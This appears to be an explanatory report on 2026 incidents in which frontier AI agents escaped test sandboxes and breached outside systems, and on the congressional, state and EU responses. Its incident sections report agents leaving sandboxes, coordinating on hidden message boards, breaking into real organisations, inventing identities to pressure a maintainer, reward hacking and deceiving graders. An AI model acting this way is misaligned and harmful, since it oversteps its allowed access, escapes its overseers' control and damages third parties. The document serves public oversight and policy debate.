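# A congressional inquiry into frontier AI development: the calls for one and the questions it would have to answer

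## Frontier AI development and the incidents of 2026

A congressional inquiry into frontier AI development would be a public investigation of how companies build, test and use their most capable AI models. Calls for one began in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing. In an August 10 letter, for example, Representative Casar's office (2026) called on Congress to hold hearings and fully investigate the first of these cases.

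A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. The incidents of 2026 involved AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. A lab can run one model as hundreds of agents at once, each with its own task.

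### From training to release

A lab first trains a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts large numbers of practice tasks, a grading program scores each attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a model finds a way to score well that the designers never intended, such as looking up the answer, and training then strengthens the shortcut. Researchers call this reward hacking, and labs put a good deal of effort into catching it. Anthropic's blog post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, reports that in February the company discarded three days of one model's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. According to the post, in April the company froze changes to its practice environments for about a month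 and flagged faults in more than a tenth of them.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It consists of many runs, which are individual sessions in which the model works on a set task while the lab logs its actions (Fortune, 2026). The evaluations at the centre of the 2026 incidents measured hacking ability. Many were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. To find out the most the model can do, the lab commonly switches off some of the filters that block dangerous activity in the public product. Safety then depends largely on the sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. The model also writes text while it works out what to do, and investigators can read this reasoning trace afterwards.

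Labs run many evaluations themselves and give some access to independent evaluators, which are outside organisations that test models or examine incidents. These include Irregular, a commercial contractor, and METR, a non-profit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department.

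Labs also use their models internally, often before release and sometimes with no release planned. This internal deployment includes writing code and automated AI research, in which AI systems do part of the work of designing, training and testing new ones. It can grow quickly. By early April, Anthropic had found that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling access and monitoring activity.

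When a lab releases a model, the public gets it with its filters on, usually together with a system card, a document in which the lab reports test results. Labs also publish safety frameworks, their rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Independent evaluators see more, but usually only what the lab has agreed to show them. Training and internal deployment stay out of view unless someone inside the lab reports on them or the effects turn up on another organisation's computers. The events of July 2026 first came to light in the second way.

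### The breaches disclosed in July and August

An "incident" is any event in which a model acted outside the limits its developer had set. The table shows who noticed each of the main incidents of 2026 and how long it then took for the public to learn of it.

| Incident | Who detected it | Who disclosed it | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face; separately OpenAI, through an alert on July 19 | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 | Two days from OpenAI's alert; about eight weeks from the first signs an OpenAI team saw |
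| Anthropic models in the systems of three organisations | Anthropic, July 23–24 | Anthropic, July 30 | Six days from detection; at least three months from the earliest break-in |
| Two labs' models in AISI's tests | AISI, July 28 | AISI, August 4 | Seven days |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | Irregular, which told OpenAI on July 29 | OpenAI, August 4 | Six days from Irregular's notice |
| Meta model in another company's systems | — | The Information and Meta, August 5 or 6 | — |
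| OpenAI agents on a disused German website | Outside researchers; possibly OpenAI, by June | Reuters, early September | About three months, if OpenAI knew by June |
| OpenAI agent in contact with a public chatbot | OpenAI | OpenAI, September 25 | Five days from the event |

On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered its production systems. It suspected an AI agent but, as the software developer Simon Willison noted, did not yet know which model was involved. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the intrusion came from its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. The models left their sandbox, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

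OpenAI gave more details on July 28. It said the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services, plus a few more during other evaluations. Hugging Face published its own report at the same time, which was 23 pages long according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gave the fullest account and traced the events back two months earlier than previous accounts had. During a training run on May 12, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal software service that many sandboxes shared. Two weeks later, an agent used the same service to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage of the service, but the leaders who handled it did not understand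 what the agents had been doing on the service. Staff rebuilt the service, which unintentionally erased the agents' message board, and restarted the evaluations. By July 8, the agents had a new board. On July 11, they were running code on Hugging Face's servers, and over the following days they took a limited amount of private data. They also got into OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster there.

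An alert finally set off an investigation on July 19, and OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face on July 20. There are at least two defensible dates for when OpenAI knew, late May if one team's knowledge counts as the company's and July 19 if it doesn't. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a second research organisation, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

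Prompted by OpenAI's July statement, Anthropic began on July 23 to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, involving six runs in total, or about one in 23,500. In the most serious, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model took credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. In the third, a model broke into a company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

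Anthropic sent notices to all three organisations on July 27. By the time it published, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Without the review, these break-ins might well have stayed unknown, and a count based on victims' complaints would not have included them.

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, which Irregular supplied, had an open connection that neither company knew about. How much this explains the models' behaviour is disputed. Irregular also tested models for other labs, and on July 29 it notified OpenAI of a similar case, in which a model had broken into a real website whose name happened to match that of the fictional target. OpenAI (2026) made the case public on August 4.

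Meta's breach became public a day or two later. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann, The Information) reported that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems and changed them, again after an error in the set-up of a test that involved Irregular. Sources differ slightly on the date. A letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) puts Meta's disclosure on August 5, while Fortune (2026) reports that The Information broke the story on Thursday, August 6, and that Meta then confirmed it. Anthropic's three incidents, OpenAI's website case and Meta's breach all happened in tests with the same contractor, so they are weaker evidence of separate failures at three labs than they appeared in the headlines, and they are a reason to question the contractor as well as the labs.

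AISI's case was different because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, to let them download tools and to make the test realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models between July 25 and 28. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

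AISI's security staff spotted unusual data transfers on July 28 and shut the runs down within about an hour. AISI's rate of ten runs in 122 is far higher than Anthropic's six in 141,006, but the two figures measure different things. AISI ran one very hard task with internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. Anthropic searched a large, mixed archive for completed break-ins.

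### Disclosures from September onwards

Until early September the public had learned of the incidents mainly from the organisations that ran the tests or suffered the break-in. Then outsiders began to find them. Reuters reported that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Within hours volunteers were finding further sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, put the number at a dozen or more. In a letter of September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) referred to nearly 20,000 posts on the German site over several weeks. It also cited the researchers' suggestion that OpenAI had learned of the activity by June and cut off access, and asked the company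 whether this was true. If so, OpenAI knew of the site before the Hugging Face breach and kept quiet about it for about three months.

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Over the next ten days, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian government website and posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online.

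OpenAI's agents had also been active on US government sites. In *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, Huamani and Burke (2026) report that OpenAI said its agents had collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and that it saw no sign of a compromise at the commission. They also report that the evaluator Transluce, working independently, found that agents which appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. The department saw no effect on its systems. OpenAI had still not confirmed the attempt a day later, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

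OpenAI's disclosures had implied that all of that activity dated from before July 20. On September 25 the company reported that, five days earlier, an agent that should have had no internet access had sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI had paused training for two weeks in late July and announced tighter sandboxes on August 18, so the agent had got past controls meant to prevent such an escape. The company stopped training its most advanced models a second time. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) adds that Transluce had evidence of a possible attack on a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, and that OpenAI had not replied to questions about it. In early November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that another internal OpenAI model had tried to get past its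 sandbox's limits and reach the internet, and that a further model had tried to deceive the AI systems grading its work.

The number of incidents depends on what is counted. By late September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens besides the Hugging Face incident, which it still ranked as the most severe on its running page of disclosures, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. On September 26 Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases. That figure comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts. Some of the cases come from tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most are not known to have done any harm outside the labs.

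Totals of that size are easy to reach when a lab makes hundreds of thousands of test runs. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs on a test that offered no other way to finish the task. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts. The count is much smaller when it includes only models that actually reached the open internet. In September Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for such models and found four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

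## Who has asked for an inquiry and what came of it

Between late July and the end of October 2026, members of Congress and campaign groups made more than a dozen requests in response to the incidents. They wanted different things, though news reports tended to describe all the requests as calls for an investigation. Most of them had no power to compel anyone to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic partly answered some of the letters. By early December, it seems, no frontier lab's chief executive had testified under oath about the breaches.

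### Earlier questioning

Congress had been questioning AI companies for three years by then. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified under oath before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models. By June 2026, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (2026), he was urging Congress to fund testing and not to require approval of models. The subcommittee's chair in 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, both wrote to Altman in 2026.

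The hearings of 2025 were mostly about competition with China. Altman spoke again on May 8, at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) hearing, and on June 25 the House select committee on China heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Other requests that year dealt with harm to users or misuse by outsiders. In September Hawley demanded documents about chatbots and children (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify about Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used the company's models against about 30 targets.

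In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives. Newsday reported that members' worries ranged from models that might refuse to take part in lethal military action to AI's energy use. The same month, two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, sent identical letters to nine companies. They asked nine questions, with answers due on May 20, about whether employees with ties to China could reach the companies' most advanced systems, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*. It is unclear how many of the companies replied. On May 8 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for a briefing on conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors and officers, and for documents going back to 2015. None of these sessions or letters was mainly about a lab's control over its own models during testing.

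### Four different demands

The calls that followed the breaches were for four different things: a briefing, a hearing, a full investigation and new law. A briefing is a private session in which a company tells members or their staff what it chooses to tell them. At a hearing, witnesses answer members' questions, usually in public, and a committee can put them under oath, which exposes them to prosecution if they lie. In a full investigation, committee staff spend months collecting documents and interviewing people well below the chief executive, and they normally publish a report. Congress can pass a new law without any of these, although lawmakers often want the facts first.

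Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its ranking Democrat, wrote to Altman on July 31 to request a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI's controls had failed and that the company hadn't noticed in real time. They also raised the complaint that safety filters can stop security staff from using a model to investigate an attack. They set no deadline and asked for no documents. Some press reports date the request to August 3, when they announced it in *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

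Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had called for hearings a day earlier, a few hours after Anthropic disclosed its break-ins. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," Trahan wrote on X, according to CFO Dive, adding that Congress should also advance the FRONTIER Act, a bill Trahan sponsors. The post was not formally addressed to anyone and named no witnesses. Also on July 30, Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, urged immediate hearings on behalf of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Branch also wanted Congress to obtain the incident reports and technical findings, and in particular to find out what happened after Hugging Face repelled the intruder and before OpenAI noticed.

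The best-known request for a hearing is one of three letters that Greg Casar sent on August 10. Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning House members. The signers asked Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, for immediate open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies, under oath, and with independent experts. They wanted testimony on what caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent and what regulation would prevent a repeat. They also raised the jobs that AI may displace, so the hearing could easily move away from the breaches.

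Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, proposed a different set of witnesses. The headline of its petition, *Tell Lawmakers*, is about investigating big AI companies, but the group is requesting a hearing with OpenAI, Hugging Face and independent security researchers under oath. Hugging Face would be a valuable addition because its staff saw the intrusion from the other side and could contradict OpenAI where the two accounts differ. The group does not display a signature count.

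Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), a letter from about 43 organisations and ten individuals, urged Congress on July 31 to open a full investigation immediately and to examine whether frontier AI requires stronger statutory safeguards and independent oversight. Many of the organisations are climate or local campaign groups, and most of the individuals are academics. The letter asks for an investigation of the Hugging Face breach alone and does not mention Anthropic's disclosure, the day before, of its own three break-ins.

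Casar's other two letters went to the companies. The letter to Altman asks 23 numbered questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), and the parallel letter to Amodei asks 17 (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Both demand the release of the logs and state that Congress must hold oversight hearings, conduct a full investigation that covers the company's culpability, and put federal guardrails in place. Casar and the other signers asked only for hearings in their letter to Johnson, who, unlike the companies, has a say in whether Congress investigates.

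Thirty-one people, all Democrats, signed at least one of the letters to OpenAI, Anthropic and Johnson. The letter to OpenAI has 29 signers, the number that Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) also gave, and the letter to Anthropic has 22. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) added these up to 51 signatures, but all 22 had also signed the letter to OpenAI, so the two letters represent 29 people. The letter to Johnson has 19 signers. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026) describes them as Casar and 18 others, and the Office of Rep. Delia Ramirez's *Ramirez, Casar Lead Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026) as two leaders and 17 others. Two of the 19, Rashida Tlaib and Eleanor Holmes Norton, signed neither of the letters to the companies.

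Hawley opened an investigation himself, as chair of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, in a letter to Altman. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* dates the letter to Tuesday, September 8, and Deccan Chronicle dates it to September 9. Mills reported that Hawley put 16 questions to OpenAI and sought a wide range of documents about the breach and the company's internal policies, with answers and documents due by October 1. Hawley cited as grounds OpenAI's August report, from which he said the company had "redacted many important details", and its decision to keep testing after staff had seen agents misbehave. Beyond the breach, Hawley wants to look into "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", after several Anthropic researchers publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Those allegations are much harder to investigate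 than a break-in, because most of the evidence is expert opinion about the future.

Senator Blumenthal's office sent its letter to Altman on September 9. Blumenthal was the only signer and asked seven questions, with answers due on September 24. The letter contains no request for a hearing or an investigation, although news coverage grouped it with the calls for an inquiry. Blumenthal also wanted mandatory independent audits of the kind one of his bills would require.

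The largest bipartisan request was also about legislation. On September 16, ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, urged House leaders to take up AI bills quickly, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). They described the incidents as "warning shots" but did not propose investigating them first.

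| Call | Addressed to | Briefing | Hearing | Full investigation | New law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trahan, July 30 | The public, on X | — | Yes | — | Yes |
| Ogles and Ramirez, July 31 | OpenAI | Yes | — | — | — |
| Public Citizen coalition, July 31 | Congress | — | — | Yes | Yes, if Congress finds a need |
| Casar and 18 others, August 10 | Speaker Johnson | — | Yes, under oath | — | As a topic for the hearing |
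| Casar and 28 others, August 10 | OpenAI | — | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Casar and 21 others, August 10 | Anthropic | — | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fight for the Future, undated | Congress | — | Yes, under oath | In the headline only | — |
| Hawley, September 8 or 9 | OpenAI | — | — | Opened one | — |
| Blumenthal, September 9 | OpenAI | — | — | — | Yes |
| Trahan, Beyer and eight others, September 16 | House leaders | — | — | — | Yes |

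Republicans and Democrats signed together only on requests for a briefing or for legislation. Democrats and campaign groups demanded that chief executives testify under oath, at a time when Republicans controlled both chambers.

Some demands went to AI companies or the Trump administration rather than Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg on August 10 and told them to pause development. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve every record of the Hugging Face breach, which may help a later inquiry more than several of the more prominent calls for one. A group of AI safety and policy researchers asked the administration for an investigation, Gizmodo reported.

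### What the companies answered

Members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing or issue a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or produce documents. The Next Web pointed out that in August those decisions lay with Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. Johnson had met Altman in June, called the meeting productive and spoken in favour of a light-touch framework. It is unclear whether he ever replied to Casar. The letters to the companies had no legal force either, but the companies could answer them without anyone's permission, and refusing would have looked bad.

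Anthropic answered on August 24, the deadline, and OpenAI on August 31, a week late. Casar published both replies on September 2 with a response to each. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) called the companies' replies insufficient, above all because neither company had released its logs.

OpenAI had largely referred Casar to material already public: a conference presentation, its own report of August 26, the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. In the follow-up letter to Altman, Casar (2026) objected that the outside investigators had had only six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. That period excluded the May message boards and the later part of the break-in to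 OpenAI's own systems. Blumenthal, relying on The New York Times, instead described the limit as data on a single week. An inquiry should get the terms of the investigators' access in writing, since so much of the public account depends on it.

Casar's list of unanswered questions includes some that no company could answer to a critic's satisfaction, like the request to commit to guardrails that guarantee no repeat. Others have a factual answer, such as how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet from a test or training environment without permission. On that question, the reply mentioned earlier activity in May and June in a footnote but gave no number.

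Casar (2026) judged Anthropic's response no better, telling Amodei that the company had failed to fully answer a majority of the questions. Anthropic did disclose for the first time that it had run follow-up experiments to test what its models believed about their surroundings, but it gave very little information about the results. It also maintained that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented all three break-ins. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. His objection is fair, but the logs alone might not settle the matter, because the claim is about what would have happened under different conditions.

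Casar had asked each company how many times in the past year a model in internal deployment had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. By Casar's account, neither company gave a figure in its reply, and outsiders can rarely learn of such events unless the company tells them.

Casar set a new deadline of September 15. It is unclear whether either company met it, but Casar was still criticising OpenAI's August 31 reply in an October 29 letter to Altman from 20 House Democrats, which suggests that no fuller reply had arrived. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due on November 13. The questions went beyond the breaches to OpenAI's treatment of its staff. The company had fired three safety researchers after finding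 that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but the researchers said they had shared nothing confidential. The members wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's training pause in place until independent oversight exists. It is unclear whether Altman answered.

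A day before that letter, the Democratic leaders of several House committees, led by Zoe Lofgren of California, asked frontier AI companies to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to Targeted News Service. This would be a more regular arrangement, though again a voluntary one. If the companies agreed, Congress would no longer have to wait for a blog post or a newspaper story to learn of an incident.

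Even less is known about what the senators received. OpenAI responded to Hawley's announcement by telling CyberScoop that it had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. It is unclear whether the company answered Hawley's 16 questions by October 1 or Blumenthal's seven by September 24. The Homeland Security briefing may well have taken place without public notice, since such sessions are private.

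The Next Web reported on August 10 that there had been no hearing and no subpoena. Little seems to have changed by the first week of November, when Casar was still saying that AI executives should testify under oath. That same week, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, treated compelled testimony as something Democrats would be able to obtain from January.

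### What Democrats say they will do in 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November election. Hendrix and Jackson note in their running list of lawmakers' plans, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026), that the party will gain subpoena power when it takes control on January 3, 2027. The party argues that the rapid growth of AI development demands action, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026).

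Democrats' plans for the AI companies themselves are still rather general. Claims Journal reports that they intend to scrutinise the most powerful companies more closely, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and to use their committees to compel testimony from industry leaders. Their promises about bills are more specific. Trahan plans to push for independent testing and for clearer liability when AI systems cause harm, and Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate majority, named energy costs from data centres as a priority. President Trump can veto any of these bills, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber. An investigation doesn't need the president's signature, so it is one of the few things the new majority can do about AI on its own.

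The request that Lofgren and the other committee leaders made in October is the clearest guide to what such an investigation might cover. They wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, asking for details of their security practices and for reports of AI tools acting in ways their designers did not intend. The request is broader than Hawley's investigation, which is aimed at OpenAI, and it includes companies that have disclosed little or nothing. Lofgren is also seeking the chair of the House Science Committee.

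Frontier AI will have to compete with other work for the committees' time. National Journal's *Democrats lay groundwork for a firehose of legislative and investigative efforts* (2026) lists Cabinet impeachments and regulatory rollbacks among the party's plans. Hendrix and Jackson sort the technology investigations alone under ten headings, one of which is AI companies and policy. The newest entries on their list, from late November, are all about the AI chipmaker Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and of the Commerce Department.

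The Nvidia case also shows how quickly Congress can act when members of both parties want answers. Three House committees scheduled a transcribed interview with Huang for December 1. Such interviews are private and recorded, and are normally voluntary and not under oath. Huang appeared at a Senate hearing two days later and acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China, the Associated Press reported. Republicans still controlled both chambers, and several had publicly criticised Huang's reinstatement as chief executive.

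When the majority changes, Ramirez, who signed both the request for a briefing and the letter to Johnson, could go from senior Democrat on the Homeland Security subcommittee to its chair. Hawley will lose the chair of the disaster management subcommittee, and the investigation of OpenAI will then continue only if a Democrat is willing to take it over.

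## What governments can already find out

California, the European Union and several federal agencies already have some way of getting information from frontier labs, and New York will join them in January. Most of this information reaches only officials, and much of it depends on the lab's consent. The Hugging Face breach shows how uneven the arrangements are. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about it, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, and the federal government had no reporting rule for AI incidents.

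### State disclosure laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to a comparison on the legal news site Mondaq. These developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes their assessment of catastrophic risks, meaning roughly 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage.

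The material most useful to an investigator is confidential. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They send these every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

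Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, and *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describe four kinds of incident: serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that comes about, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards.

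The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on evading safeguards could have covered it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's version of that clause applies only to deception that happens outside an evaluation and increases catastrophic risk. If California's clause works the same way, a lab can argue that it doesn't cover an escape during a hacking test. A weakness of this argument is that a test of hacking ability is not a test of whether a model will deceive its developer.

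An incident report could fit on half a page, with no logs or reasoning traces. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state may pass incident reports to the federal government, so a congressional committee could try to get them from a federal agency as well as from California. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is little for companies of this size.

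New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress sits. The governor signed the final version in March 2026. It requires a report within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and contain the same four items as in California, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows. Large developers must also file a statement identifying the company and, if it is privately held, its owners, and share the cost of running the scheme, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

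The department's rule-making power may matter more than the shorter deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes that power as broad, so the office may be able to ask for more than the statute lists. The deadline's effect will also depend on when the 72 hours begin. A Mondaq table that predates the final amendment says they begin when the company determines that an incident has occurred. Under such a rule, OpenAI's 72 hours might not have started until July 19, seven or eight weeks after one team noticed some of the agents' activity.

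### The European Union's powers

The EU has the strongest legal powers of any government over the American labs' models. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software company Black Duck points out in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that the EU's AI Act has required documentation and cooperation from developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since August 2, 2026. According to The Next Web, it can demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

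The Act's strictest duties apply to developers of models that pose what it calls systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. These developers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require incidents to be independently investigated or developers to share what they learned with other labs.

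By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

Whether the Act covers the tests that led to the breaches is in dispute. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption excludes them, The Next Web reported. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, as well as models developed solely for scientific research. OpenAI says it never meant to release the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach, so it could rely on these exemptions for that model. They would be harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026)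 describes one of the two models as already public when OpenAI disclosed the breach, and that can only be Sol.

The Commission could reply in two ways. The Act's exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents certainly acted on real systems, although the drafters probably meant tests that a developer deliberately runs in the real world. Under the Commission's own guidelines, a model's life cycle and some of the developer's duties also begin at the main training run, not at release. If the exemption still applies, the EU will have little power over most of what labs do before release, when many of the 2026 incidents happened. Even if the Commission wins, Congress may not see the evidence, because the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

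### Federal testing agreements and the June order

The US government's access to frontier models depends on agreements with developers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has agreements with at least five companies. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provide access to major new models before and after public release, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Those two agreements do not provide for making the results public. Hogue-Spears told CPO Magazine that Google, Microsoft and xAI also had voluntary testing agreements by June. It is unclear whether Meta has one.

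CAISI used to publish some of its findings but has stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The centre now has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If this is true, a committee that wants CAISI's test results may need the cooperation of the White House as well as the Commerce Department.

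Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created another voluntary way for the government to get access to frontier models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and contains no penalty for developers that don't take part.

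The details, which the administration settled with the companies in August, were still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present a national-security risk, but one source said it doesn't clearly define either condition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside it. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible.

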